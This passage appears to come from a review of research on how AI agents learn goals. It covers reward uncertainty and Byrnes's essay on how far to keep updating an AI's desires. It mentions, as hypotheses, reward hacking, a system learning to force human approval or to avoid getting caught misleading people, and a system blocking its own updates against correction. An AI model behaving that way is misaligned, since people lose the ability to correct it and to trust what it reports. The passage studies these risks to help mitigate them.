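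Fortune (2023) reported that an agent from the start-up Aligned AI formed two hypotheses about its objective in CoinRun, going right and getting the coin. It settled on the coin after 50 examples with the coin in different places. Such examples can show an agent that the two goals differ, but the agent needs some further assumption or evidence to work out which one its designers wanted.

More recent work uses uncertainty about reward in other ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that lowers the score of actions whose reward is uncertain, for instance because simulated human judges disagree. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) is a theoretical proposal in which the agent hands control to a mentor when the total reward it expects falls too low.

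*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to language models, training them on maths problems with unreliable judges. These models did better on an unfamiliar set of competition problems when they had several attempts at each, which suggests that their answers became more usefully varied. The goal was always a correct answer, so the result provides little evidence about whether goals transfer.

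### Revising desires after training

If the corridor robot keeps learning in a new building, it can discover that red balls earn no reward. But if its reward comes from a camera system that misclassifies a poster of a mug as a real mug, the same learning rule that corrects its desire for balls also gives it a desire for the poster. With a step size of 0.1, seven visits raise the poster's estimated value from 0 to 0.52. If the developers had turned off learning before moving the robot to the new building, it would have ignored the poster but kept chasing red balls.

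*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a dilemma about how much to update the desires of hypothetical future systems that plan with a world model and learn their desires from reward. More updating makes a system's desires match the reward more closely, including its mistakes. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the system might learn to force people to approve. If the updates stop, its desires depend on what it happened to learn first and may not suit later circumstances.

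Stopping training early would work if systems learned the intended desire before the loopholes, but Byrnes doubts that they do. A system probably learns "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them.

Byrnes prefers to pause only some updates, and thinks human compassion works this way. On this account, people learn what compassion calls for when others are present. They don't unlearn it when they get away with harming someone who is absent, because the relevant part of the brain has stopped updating. Deciding what to pause is difficult because blocking updates can also preserve mistakes. A fear of spiders, for example, can survive thousands of harmless encounters because the fear itself prevents the correction.

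A capable system might also control its own updates, as people do when they avoid cigarettes so they don't start wanting them. This would protect good desires from a faulty reward, but it would also protect bad ones from correction. Byrnes offers no general solution and reports no experiments.

According to Byrnes, the more serious danger of stopping updates is that the concepts in a desire may not extend to new situations, a problem much like model splintering. Suppose developers gave a system a fixed desire for "human flourishing". When people ask whether a new technology would help humans flourish, they consult their own reactions to it, and those reactions help determine what they mean by "flourishing". A system without similar reactions would have only the associations it had already learned, which may conflict.

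A commenter on the essay replies that language models already reason well about fairly unusual moral cases, using intuitions they learned partly from human writing. Byrnes had already responded to a similar objection in the essay, arguing that such cases are not really new to the models because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The disagreement is partly about where moral judgement comes from. If people learn much of it from their culture, as the commenter thinks, a model can learn it from text too, but if it depends on innate reactions that people keep consulting, a model would need something that plays the same role.
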